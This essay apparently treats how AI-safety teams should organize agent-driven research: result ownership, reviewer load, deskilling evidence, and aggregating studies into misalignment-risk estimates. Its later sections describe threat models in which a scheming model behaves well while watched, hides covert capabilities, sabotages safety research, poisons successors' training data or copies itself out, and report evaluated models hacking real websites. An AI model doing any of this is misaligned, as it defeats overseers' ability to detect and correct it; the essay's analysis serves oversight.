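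Large physics collaborations spread responsibility much more widely. ATLAS and CMS, the two biggest experiments at the particle physics laboratory CERN, each list roughly 3,000 authors in alphabetical order, and most of them had no direct part in any given analysis. In return, the analysts must defend their work to a committee of members who didn't take part in it, and then the whole collaboration can comment before the paper goes to a journal. This is thorough, but it takes months and depends on analysts who can explain their choices. An agent will also give an explanation when asked, but the explanation may be a plausible story made up afterward. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML conference, argues that science has so far relied on contributors whom others could question and sanction, and that agents break this assumption.

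OpenAI signs its AI-generated mathematics papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration that reserves credit for humans. A company's signature at least identifies an organization that can issue a correction, and Claude's name helps readers judge how much to trust the method. But neither names a person who knows the work and will answer for it. The invented team should therefore record three things on every report: the agent and its version, the people who contributed, and the accountable owner.

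### Blame that falls on nobody, or on the wrong person

Naming an owner doesn't by itself make anyone responsible in a meaningful sense. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) describe how a "responsibility gap" can arise in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*. The AI agent can't bear responsibility because it isn't a moral agent. The people around it may have had too little training, not known its limits, or been unable to verify a result too complicated for them. In such cases it would be unfair to hold them fully responsible, so no one bears full responsibility.

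People rarely leave blame unassigned after a disaster. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that they tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the machine and of those who designed and managed it.

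One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but they were relying on the information the designers gave them, in a plant whose managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter.

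Things went differently with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not tell that anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer's software. Elish expects misplaced blame mainly right after a highly publicized accident. A research team could therefore hold off on blaming the owner of a bad result until somebody has looked at who chose the test, who set the deadline and what the owner could see.

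A tired reviewer who approves 25 code changes every afternoon is in a position much like the operators'. If one of those changes disables a monitor, the record will show her name, and a manager can truthfully report that a human approved it. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, which deals with AI in research-ethics applications, argues that people must be in charge as well as in the loop if anyone is to hold them accountable. For the owner of an agent's result, being in charge requires at least three things:

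- **Time.** She has enough working hours to understand each result she signs, and her manager counts those hours as work.
- **Access.** She can open the code, the logs and the raw outputs, question the agent and order a rerun without asking the people who want the result.
- **The power to refuse.** She can hold back a result, and the project stops relying on it while she does.

The owner also has to be able to judge the work, which depends on training and practice. The power to refuse is probably the easiest of the three to grant on paper and then take away. To protect it, the team can let a manager overrule the owner only in writing, and make that manager the owner of the result. Confident managers will accept this, and the others may ask for another test. The team should also track how often owners refuse. If auditors keep finding flawed reports and an owner hasn't refused one in six months,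 she either misses the flaws or doesn't feel free to object.

### Roles for the invented team

US rules for safety studies of chemicals offer a good model for separating roles. The eCFR's *Organization and Personnel* requires a laboratory's management to name a study director before a study begins, and to replace the director promptly if necessary. The director is the "single point of study control" and is responsible for both the technical work and the interpretation of the results. A quality assurance unit inspects the study while it is running, checks that the final report reflects the raw data, and signs a statement of when it inspected and what it reported. This unit must be entirely separate from the people who direct and conduct the study it is inspecting.

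The invented team could divide its work in a similar way:

| Role | What the person does | Roles to keep separate in the same study |
|---|---|---|
| Question setter | Chooses the question and writes down which decision the answer will inform | Checker and test keeper |
| Owner | Approves the plan, reads the result, signs or refuses it, and answers for it later | Checker, test keeper and, for important results, decision-maker |
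| Checker | Reviews the work, has it repeated where necessary, and tries to refute it | All others |
| Test keeper | Guards the hidden test questions and the list of planted errors, and draws the random audits | All others |
| Decision-maker | Decides whether the team acts on the result | Checker, test keeper and, for important results, owner |

Agents can help with all of these jobs, but they don't hold any of the roles. It is often best for the same person to set the question and own the result, because she knows what the answer is for. She shouldn't also check the result, since she will tend to read the report with her own idea of the experiment in mind. An owner who has spent a month on a training method will usually want the team to adopt it, so someone else should make that decision. The decision-maker shouldn't pick the checker, especially when a product launch depends on the answer.

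For example, a team might use AI agents to search for a training method that makes a model less sycophantic. Ana sets the question and is responsible for the result. She approves the agents' plan and the controls before any training starts. Ben checks the work and asks a second agent to reimplement the winning method from its description. Chloe, who keeps the hidden test questions, runs the final test and gives Ana and Ben the score at the same time. Ana signs a report that makes a narrower claim than the agent did, and David, who runs model training, decides whether to use the method. If the team finds six months later that the method makes models rude, Ana has to explain what the evidence was, and David has to explain why he thought it was sufficient.

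The separation applies within each study, so Ben can own one study and check another. This lets a small team fill all five roles. But if Ana and Ben always check each other's work, each has a reason to go easy on the other. Choosing the checker at random from people who know the subject well enough avoids this.

Nobody in the table has the job of checking the question setter. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the tasks that are hard to supervise, and a badly chosen question produces no error that a reviewer of the report would notice. Once a month, the team could review its list of questions with someone outside the project and ask which important ones nobody has taken up.

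### How many reports one person can own

Suppose an owner needs 45 minutes per report to read it and the checker's comments, open a few raw outputs and decide whether to sign. This is in addition to the checker's half day. She could handle ten reports in an uninterrupted eight-hour day, but few people have such days. If she can set aside four hours, she can own five reports.

She also has to answer for results after she signs them. If one result in ten later raises a question that takes two hours to resolve, that adds an average of 12 minutes per report. Each report then takes 57 minutes, and her limit falls to about four a day. The team's agents deliver 12 reports a day, of which software releases three under rules that already have an owner. The other nine need 9 × 57 minutes, or about eight and a half hours. Two owners with four hours each per day would slowly fall behind. With three owners,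 each gets three reports a day and has capacity for 4.2. By the queueing formula, a report then takes 1 / (4.2 − 3), or a little over 0.8 days, to get through.

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that a research team might appoint an "AI guarantor", one contributor who takes responsibility for the integrity of everything AI helped to produce. This could work well on a team that publishes a few papers a year. On the invented team, the guarantor would need those eight and a half hours every day and would soon be signing reports unread, becoming a moral crumple zone. Giving each result its own owner is safer, though less tidy.

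Results also accumulate, and an owner who signs three a day will have signed 180 after sixty working days, too many to remember. The team could archive any result that nobody has used for three months and require anyone who wants to revive it to find an owner first. The same rule can apply when an owner leaves and no colleague is willing to take over a result, which also helps show how well anyone understands it.

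Laboratories that screen cervical smears for signs of cancer have legal limits on this kind of load. ASCT (2012), a professional society for the people who do the screening, quotes the US rule, which allows one person at most 100 slides in 24 hours. The supervisor sets each person's limit according to performance and reassesses it at least every six months. The rule also forbids laboratories to use the 100 as a target. Screening 100 slides in an eight-hour day leaves just under five minutes for each. New York State has had a stricter limit of 80 slides per eight-hour workday. In August 2026 its public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), proposed raising this to 100 slides over at least eight hours spent examining them.

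The results were less encouraging when machines began to help. Imaging devices pick out the parts of a slide that a person should look at. When the first one reached the market in 2003, the Food and Drug Administration set its limit at 200 slides a day, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. The pathologist Tarik Elsheikh says the most striking result was higher productivity rather than better detection, and that some laboratories began encouraging screeners to meet "expectations", which the law doesn't treat as targets.

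An AI summary that cuts an owner's reading time from 45 minutes to 25 per report would create the same temptation. Her manager could give her nearly twice as many reports, or she could use the 20 minutes to look at more raw outputs. The team should raise her limit only if she and her checkers still catch as many planted errors as before. Research reports vary much more than slides, so no single limit will suit every owner. But setting an individual maximum, reviewing it twice a year and never using it as a goal seems worth copying.

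### A central checking group or checkers in each project

The five reviewers could form a central group, or each could belong to a project. A central group can share one queue, which keeps delays much shorter than separate queues would. Its members also see work from every project, so they are more likely to notice when three teams rely on the same faulty scoring script. They also don't have to work every day with a project leader they have annoyed, or depend on that person for a promotion.

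A checker inside a project sees the plan before the agents run it, when a mistake takes ten minutes to correct. She knows that last month's dataset had duplicate questions and that the agent tends to overstate weak results. Over time, though, she comes to share the project's assumptions. Lee and Walsh's argument for mutual understanding supports placing her inside the project, while the chemical-safety rules support keeping her outside it. Under those rules, the quality assurance unit mainly verifies that people followed the protocol and reported the data accurately. A central group can do that without deep knowledge of the subject, but it is harder for an outsider to judge whether a test measures sycophancy or something else.

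A mixed arrangement seems best for the invented team. All five reviewers belong to a central group and share one queue, and their pay and promotion don't depend on the projects they review. Each has a home project, where she attends the weekly meeting and comments on plans. She can do quick looks there, but a reviewer from another project does the full review of the home project's most important results. She changes her home project about once a year.

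This takes some time, because an outsider has to learn the background. If it adds an hour per report, using outsiders for all five daily full reviews would add five hours. The team had only about one person-day left for audits, the backlog and unexpected work, so it would not have time for a half-day audit. Using outsiders for only the two most important reports would add two hours and leave six. For results that could decide whether a company releases a model, the team may need assessors from outside the company, because even a central group may be too close when its members work for the same company.

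### Proposals for AI research groups

Some people in AI safety expect a larger change than a new set of roles. They imagine many specialized agents, with different agents reviewing literature, generating hypotheses, and running experiments, and AI project leads that report to a person and ask for guidance. Every researcher would then direct something like a small research institution. They argue that organizations are adapting more slowly than the models improve, much as factories had to invent quality control and new ways of managing people before assembly lines worked well. They advise teams to start from their existing workflow, improve it step by step, and treat early mistakes as a chance to build better quality control.

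Starting from existing work seems right, but using AI project leads in a fleet adds another step where caveats can get lost. An experiment agent reports to a lead, the lead summarizes the report for the researcher, and the researcher may read a confident paragraph about a result that depended on one lucky run. The owner should therefore be able to go directly from any sentence in the summary to the log behind it, and should do so for at least one claim per report.

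Bowkis and colleagues expect that in a later stage of automation, people will be in a position like that of a funder evaluating the results of a grant. A funder can reasonably judge whether a project was worth the money without being able to defend its methods, because the scientists who received the grant answer for those. If agents replace the scientists, nobody can answer for the methods. A team moving in this direction should keep a human owner between the agents and the people who allocate resources, and accept that this limits how many projects it can run.

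Nobody yet knows which arrangement works best, so Bowkis and colleagues want experiments on team structure. The invented team could run a small one by randomly assigning each planted error to a checker from the home project or one from elsewhere. If one kind of checker catches 70% of planted errors and the other 50%, the team would need about 93 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At ten planted errors a month, this would take more than a year and a half, and the agents would have changed by then. Several companies could get an answer in a few months if they agreed on one protocol and pooled their results.

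## Keeping researchers able to judge the agents' work

An owner can refuse a bad result only if she can recognize one. Most of today's reviewers learned to recognize bad results by running experiments themselves, and agents now run many of those experiments. A team's reviewers could therefore become worse at reviewing over a few years, even if the team divides its roles sensibly and gives everyone enough time.

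### The ironies of automation

Engineers faced this problem when computers took over the routine control of industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. An operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes her worse at both tasks.

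Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a computer run the plant, the experienced operator may control it like a beginner, and she has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Her understanding fades too, because people remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would never acquire the same skills.

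Even a highly motivated person can't watch closely for rare events for more than about half an hour. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator can judge only whether those decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

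Automatic release in clinical laboratories divides the work in a similar way. The software at the Turkish hospital described earlier releases 71% of individual results, so specialists mostly see the ones that broke a rule. A laboratory could test whether this affects their judgment by having them judge a mixture of old results, both ordinary and rule-breaking, without the software.

Bainbridge drew mainly on studies of operators who might have only minutes or seconds to act. A reviewer can spend an afternoon on a report, look things up and ask a colleague, so losing speed or fine control matters much less to her. Bainbridge's point about knowledge that develops only through use applies more directly.

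### The case that oversight harms the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can follow, and keeps asking for permission to continue. After enough of these requests, people stop reading what they approve. They also get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning what they find, because the agent now does the work that gave them that practice.

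People who review agents' work are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. They are also more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. If an AI developer then trains new agents on the approvals of tired reviewers, the training rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next review worse.

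Some object that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and a long series of actions is much harder to follow. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that people rarely study explanations closely and may trust a system more just because it provides them.

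The position paper reports no new experiment, and much of the research it cites is about people who used AI to write essays or code. Such studies can show that people lose practice when they delegate a task, but not that checking the result harms them. A reviewer who examines a report closely and finds the fault may well learn something. The slogan therefore applies more to a person who approves 25 code changes every afternoon than to one who does two full reviews a day.

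### Endoscopists who worked with AI

Medicine provides a more direct test of lost skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centers introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

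Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterward they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk found the result surprising and suspected that the doctors had come to rely on AI too much. Two experiments that the researchers cite fit this explanation. In one, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

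There are good reasons for doubt, and Budzyń and colleagues raise many of them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations as before. The doctors may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they looked. The centers with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

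The results with AI switched on are also puzzling. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Randomized trials have put the benefit of AI at about 8 percentage points, so the rate should have risen. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were looking less carefully even with AI, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

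A Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
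|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline in Poland, if AI caused it, might then be a temporary habit of looking less carefully. Such a habit could fade in a hospital that switches its software off, but a research team will presumably keep its agents. A reviewer with this habit would need feedback on what she misses more than she would need to relearn her job.

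### Programmers who learn with AI

Several experiments with programmers and students tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. Anthropic ran a randomized trial with software developers partly because people need coding skills to catch an AI system's errors. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), developers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. Those who asked the AI questions tended to keep what they had learned, while those who delegated the work to it tended not to.

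*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* compares other trials, which differ in their overall effect but show the same pattern. In one trial with 211 people, access to an assistant improved scores on a later test taken without AI, mainly for people who had asked it to explain concepts. Across trials with 1,222 people in total, help from AI made later unaided work worse, mainly for people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In each case participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more diligent ones may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway.

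*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that students who used AI scored 89% on their code, against 69% for those who worked alone. But immediately afterward, only 48% of the AI users could accurately recall a line they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. Recalling a line is a crude measure of understanding, and an owner can always look at the code, but someone who can't remember any of it will find it harder to explain why it works.

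These studies cover hours or weeks of learning, so they are better evidence about newcomers than about experts. Newcomers, the later generation that Bainbridge had in mind, may be the larger worry. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed 48 programmers. Of the 14 with less than five years' experience, 12 had spent two years or less programming without AI.

Some of Anthropic's staff share the concern. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and described a "paradox of supervision" in which supervising Claude takes the same coding skills that heavy use of Claude may erode. One engineer explained that a person who tracks down a hard bug reads a lot of irrelevant code but learns how the system works by doing so. Others weren't worried. One expected to regain lost skills if needed, and another doubted that coding would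 ever go back to the way it was. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

### What empty help sessions may mean

The drop in attendance at OpenAI's troubleshooting office hours, mentioned earlier, could reflect either progress or lost knowledge. OpenAI also reports fewer posts in one of the main channels where its researchers ask other teams for technical help, and knows of no other human-run channel where posts have risen to make up for the drop. The team that stopped holding office hours now spends that time improving its systems.

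The simplest explanation is that agents fix broken experiments well and quickly. A researcher who used to wait until Thursday for an answer now gets one in minutes, and the experts no longer have to explain the same error message every week. OpenAI's evidence for this is partly anecdotal, but it is consistent with the rise in agents' success rates.

A help session also taught people things they hadn't come to ask about. When three teams told the expert in one week that their scores had jumped after the same software update, the expert could guess that the update was at fault. A junior researcher waiting her turn learned how a colleague had traced a strange result to a duplicated dataset. If an agent fixes each problem for one person, nobody may notice that the problems share a cause. A senior engineer at Anthropic regretted that junior colleagues ask fewer questions, but added that they get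 better answers from Claude and learn faster.

A team can check which explanation is right with little effort, though attendance figures don't show it. Once a month, it could pick ten faults that agents fixed and ask the researchers concerned what went wrong and which other experiments it might have affected. If most of them can answer, the sessions were probably just a slow way to get help. If they can't, the team could bring back a monthly session to discuss faults that agents have already fixed. An agent can collect the cases from the logs and point out similar ones.

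### Do agents still need researchers' ideas?

A team has less reason to preserve people's expertise if agents no longer benefit from it. In Anthropic's August study, the agents did no better when they started from researchers' ideas than when they chose their own direction. The researchers all had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the failures, so the result is evidence that a team can stop asking people for starting ideas in such searches.

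Both sets of agents had read the same published research, so the experiment tested only whether one more idea from a person helped. As Chen and colleagues point out, this means it doesn't show that human ideas were useless. In the work on sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an approach that people had already published.

The agents could recover from a bad starting idea because they could see which methods worked on benchmarks that people had chosen and checked. On a fuzzy task, such as deciding whether a new test measures deception, they would have no score to help them correct a bad judgment. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to tasks that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and say that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

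The study therefore gives reviewers a reason to change which skills they practice, but not to stop practicing. They probably don't need to stay good at inventing training methods for an existing benchmark, but they do need to recognize a misleading test, an unsupported conclusion or a question not worth asking. Bainbridge's argument suggests that they should still run some experiments themselves, because people who have never designed a test that failed may not see how someone else's could fail.

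### Practices that preserve judgment

The invented team has five reviewers, and people read nine of its 12 reports each day. It could adopt any of these practices:

| Practice | What the team does | Cost per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Projects by hand | Each reviewer spends one day in ten on a small study without agents | 4 hours |
| Predictions | Reviewers take five minutes per report to write down what they expect before they see the result | 45 minutes |
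| Rotation | Once a year each reviewer swaps places with a researcher who runs studies, and both need a week to settle in | About 1.8 hours |
| Apprenticeship | A senior reviewer spends an hour a day with a junior one | 1 hour |
| Limit on reading | Nobody reads reports closely for more than six hours a day | None, if other work fills the remaining hours |

Together these take about seven and a half hours a day, nearly all of the one person-day the team had left for audits, the backlog and unexpected work. The team will have to choose among them or use some of the hours for two purposes at once.

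**Doing some projects by hand** is an old recommendation. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant manually for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impractical. Some Anthropic engineers occasionally solve a problem themselves even when they know Claude could do it. Nobody has shown how much of this is enough. In the Polish study, the doctors still did 648 of 1,382 examinations without AI after it was introduced, so if AI caused the decline, doing nearly half of the examinations unaided did not prevent it.

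Practice may need feedback to keep reviewers' skills up. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out, but a reviewer can compare her own analysis with an agent's and ask a colleague to explain the differences. Her practice should resemble the work she has to judge, such as reading a hundred transcripts or designing a test, rather than routine coding. The team already plans to spend five days every two weeks testing an important claim in a new way, which averages the same four hours a day. If reviewers do some of these tests without agents, they get their practice without much additional work, although each test will probably take longer.

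**Predictions** take the least effort of these measures, after the limit on reading. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see an agent's, and cite earlier experiments in which similar steps reduced over-reliance. They also warn that users may dislike systems that work this way. The prediction that helps the team decide whether a result is surprising can also serve as this record, as long as the reviewer makes it herself.

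The team can give a reviewer feedback with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability she stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the method helped and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. A reviewer who always says 80% but is right only 60% of the time averages 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, so she would do better by always saying 50%. The team should score predictions only against results that somebody has repeated, because otherwise it may teach reviewers to predict the agents' mistakes.

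The case for **rotation** rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. A reviewer who ran studies last month knows where the current agents take shortcuts and is less willing to accept vague reports. But if she ran those studies with agents, she has refreshed her knowledge of agents more than her ability to work without them. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest alternating between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The Polish doctors were in effect doing that, so rotation alone may not be enough.

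The evidence on apprenticeships is somewhat better, and it doesn't support keeping juniors away from AI. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss among inexperienced doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later independent work, though the study included only six doctors. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* suggests a sensible rule, that juniors should ask an assistant for hints and explanations but not for solutions.

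Some guidance during training also seems to help. In *Context-Specific Instruction* (2025), novice programmers who had learned debugging without guidance slowed to 31 minutes per task after a three-week break, while two groups with some guidance held steady at 25 and 22 minutes. The groups were small, and several of the study's comparisons were not statistically significant. On the invented team, a junior could review a report alone, write down her verdict, and then spend the hour comparing it with the senior reviewer's. She would see what she had missed while the case was still fresh in her mind, and the senior reviewer would have to explain judgments she usually makes without thinking.

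The evidence for **limits on reading time** is weaker than it seems. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cites applies to watching a display on which very little happens, and reading a difficult report is more varied. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and shifts because fatigue is inevitable, but they don't say how many hours a reviewer can manage.

The daily limit on close reading greatly affects how long reports take to get through review. At four hours per full review and one per quick look, the team's daily reports need 24 hours of close reading. A limit of five hours per person would provide 25 hours, the equivalent of 6.25 full reviews a day when 6 are needed. By the queueing formula, a report would then take 1 / (6.25 − 6), or four days, on average. A limit of six hours would cut the average to two thirds of a day. Reviewers can do audits between reports, because audits can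 wait, and spend their other two hours on experiments or with juniors.

To learn whether any of these practices work, the team has to test its reviewers without their AI tools. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers can produce the same work with AI but differ in the skill they have acquired. Small losses of skill are hard to detect, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 60% in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, the team would need about 356 errors in each period. At ten errors a month, each period would last about three years. The team will therefore have to choose its practices long before its own records can show whether its reviewers are getting worse.

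## Combining many results into one judgement of safety

A skilled reviewer can decide whether one report is sound, but before a company releases a model, somebody also has to decide what hundreds of reports mean together. The hypothetical team's agents deliver 720 reports in sixty working days. Even if every report were correct, the team could still draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

### How sound results lead to a wrong assessment

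An overall safety assessment can be a formal argument, a risk report or one person's judgment. Bowkis and colleagues want its estimate to be calibrated, so that about 2% of the models rated at a 2% risk of scheming are in fact scheming.

Each study measures only a stand-in for alignment, such as an honesty score or the behavior of a "model organism" (a model deliberately trained to misbehave). Even if the result is correct for the stand-in, how much it shows about a more capable model with real responsibilities is a separate judgment. A reviewer doesn't check that judgment by tracing the figures back to the logs.

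The studies are also prone to correlated errors because they share agents, reviewers and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the "persona selection model", roughly the idea that training selects a character for the model to play and that the model's behavior follows from that character. If this idea is wrong, all ten papers lose their value.

Comparing the studies two at a time won't always reveal such a link. If you flip two fair coins, knowing the first result doesn't help you predict the second, or whether the two match. But if you know both the first result and whether the coins match, you also know the second. A group of studies can be linked in the same way even if no two of them are.

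### Ten favorable studies

Suppose the team starts with a 20% chance that a model is misaligned. It runs ten studies, and each gives a result that is twice as likely from an aligned model as from a misaligned one. If the studies are independent, the calculation has three steps:

1. Turn the 20% into odds of misaligned to aligned, which are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.
2. Halve the odds once for each study. Ten halvings divide them by 2^10 = 1,024, which gives about 0.00024.
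3. Turn the odds back into a probability, which is about 0.02%.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. The team thinks there is a 10% chance that this is false, in which case the studies would have come out favorably whatever the model was like. A misaligned model then has two ways to get ten good results. If the assumption holds, it is only 1/1,024 as likely to get them as an aligned model. If the assumption fails, it is just as likely. Overall, its chance relative to an aligned model's is

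0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

The odds of misalignment are therefore 0.25 × 0.101, or about 0.025, which is a probability of about 2.5%. This is a hundred times the first answer, which was based on the same ten studies.

Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the 10% chance that the assumption is false, so more studies of the same kind hardly help. Even a thousand of them would leave the risk at 2.4%. One more study that didn't need the assumption would halve it to about 1.2%. Testing the assumption itself could help even more, since cutting the chance that it is false from 10% to 1% would reduce the risk to about 0.3%. The team could also have planned for five studies to rest on one assumption and five on another. If each assumption had an independent 10% chance of being false, the risk would have been about 0.4%.

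The 10% is a guess, and there is no agreed method for choosing it. The team can at least check for obvious problems by running all ten studies on a known-fault control, a model it has trained to misbehave secretly.

One commenter on the LessWrong post by Bowkis and colleagues thinks wasted effort is a bigger problem than overconfidence. Readers know that agents' work contains errors and will discount it, so millions of ag 
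ents' papers might persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones would. That seems right about careful readers today, but discounting each study separately doesn't prevent overconfidence. If the team counts each favorable result as 1.1 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, ten studies leave the risk at about 9%, which is suitably cautious. After 73 studies it is back at 0.02%, and the team's agents can write 73 reports in about six days. The team has to apply the discount to the assumption the studies share, however many studies rest on it.

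### When later events can't correct the error

Scientists have often shared mistaken beliefs. Most physicists of the nineteenth century believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Laboratories can usually tolerate such mistakes because later work exposes them, as when another group fails to repeat a result or a drug that looked promising in a screen does nothing for patients. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology.

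If a deployed model was wrongly judged safe, the failure that reveals the mistake may be the harm the assessment was meant to prevent. A scheming model might also show no failure for a long time, because it has a reason to behave well while people are watching. Meanwhile, it may become one of the agents that assess its successor. If each of ten successive models had an independent 2.5% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one was misaligned would be 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%.

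Developers do get some feedback before then. They can release a model in stages, beginning where a mistake would do little damage. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, that Anthropic now reviews a model before its own staff use it widely, and that it first deployed its unreleased "Model 2" only in places with better controls. Researchers can also test their methods on weaker models. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models tend to state their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive.

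Such feedback has already changed one assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low" because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. But Mowshowitz points out that models had unintended internet access during Anthropic's evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company discovered late, only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

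Staged release is also better at exposing a model that misbehaves carelessly than one that waits for a good opportunity. Mowshowitz argues that an AI that understands what it would lose by being caught may hold back until it expects to succeed, much as people do when they have only one chance. If so, good behavior in a small deployment is weak evidence of good behavior in a large one. Before each stage, the team could write down which kinds of misalignment that stage would reveal, and count a month without incidents as evidence against only those kinds.

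### Structured safety arguments

In a structured safety argument, the developer divides the claim that a model is safe into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 has this form. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, explains how it works. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in the training data of later models, or copying itself to outside computers. It then separates misalignment it already knows about from two unknown kinds, one that would appear across many situations and one that would appear only in particular circumstances. For each kind, the risk is a product:

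risk = chance that it exists × harm expected if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The argument that the risk is low consists of eight numbered claims. This improves on a general statement of confidence, because a critic can reject one claim and see which conclusions depend on it.

The first claim in this case is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught. Several later claims depend on it because they treat the lack of observed misbehavior as evidence that there is little misbehavior, which makes sense only if a model couldn't have hidden it. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims fail if the first is false.

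The multiplication can then mislead in the same way as the ten studies. In an invented example, the chance that misalignment exists might be 5%, the chance that it leads to a serious attempt at harm 20%, and the chance that safeguards miss the attempt 10%. The product is 0.1%. But there might also be a 10% chance that the model has strong covert abilities, in which case the three figures would then be 15%, 40% and 90%, and their product 5.4%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5.4%, or about 0.6%, which is six times the original answer.

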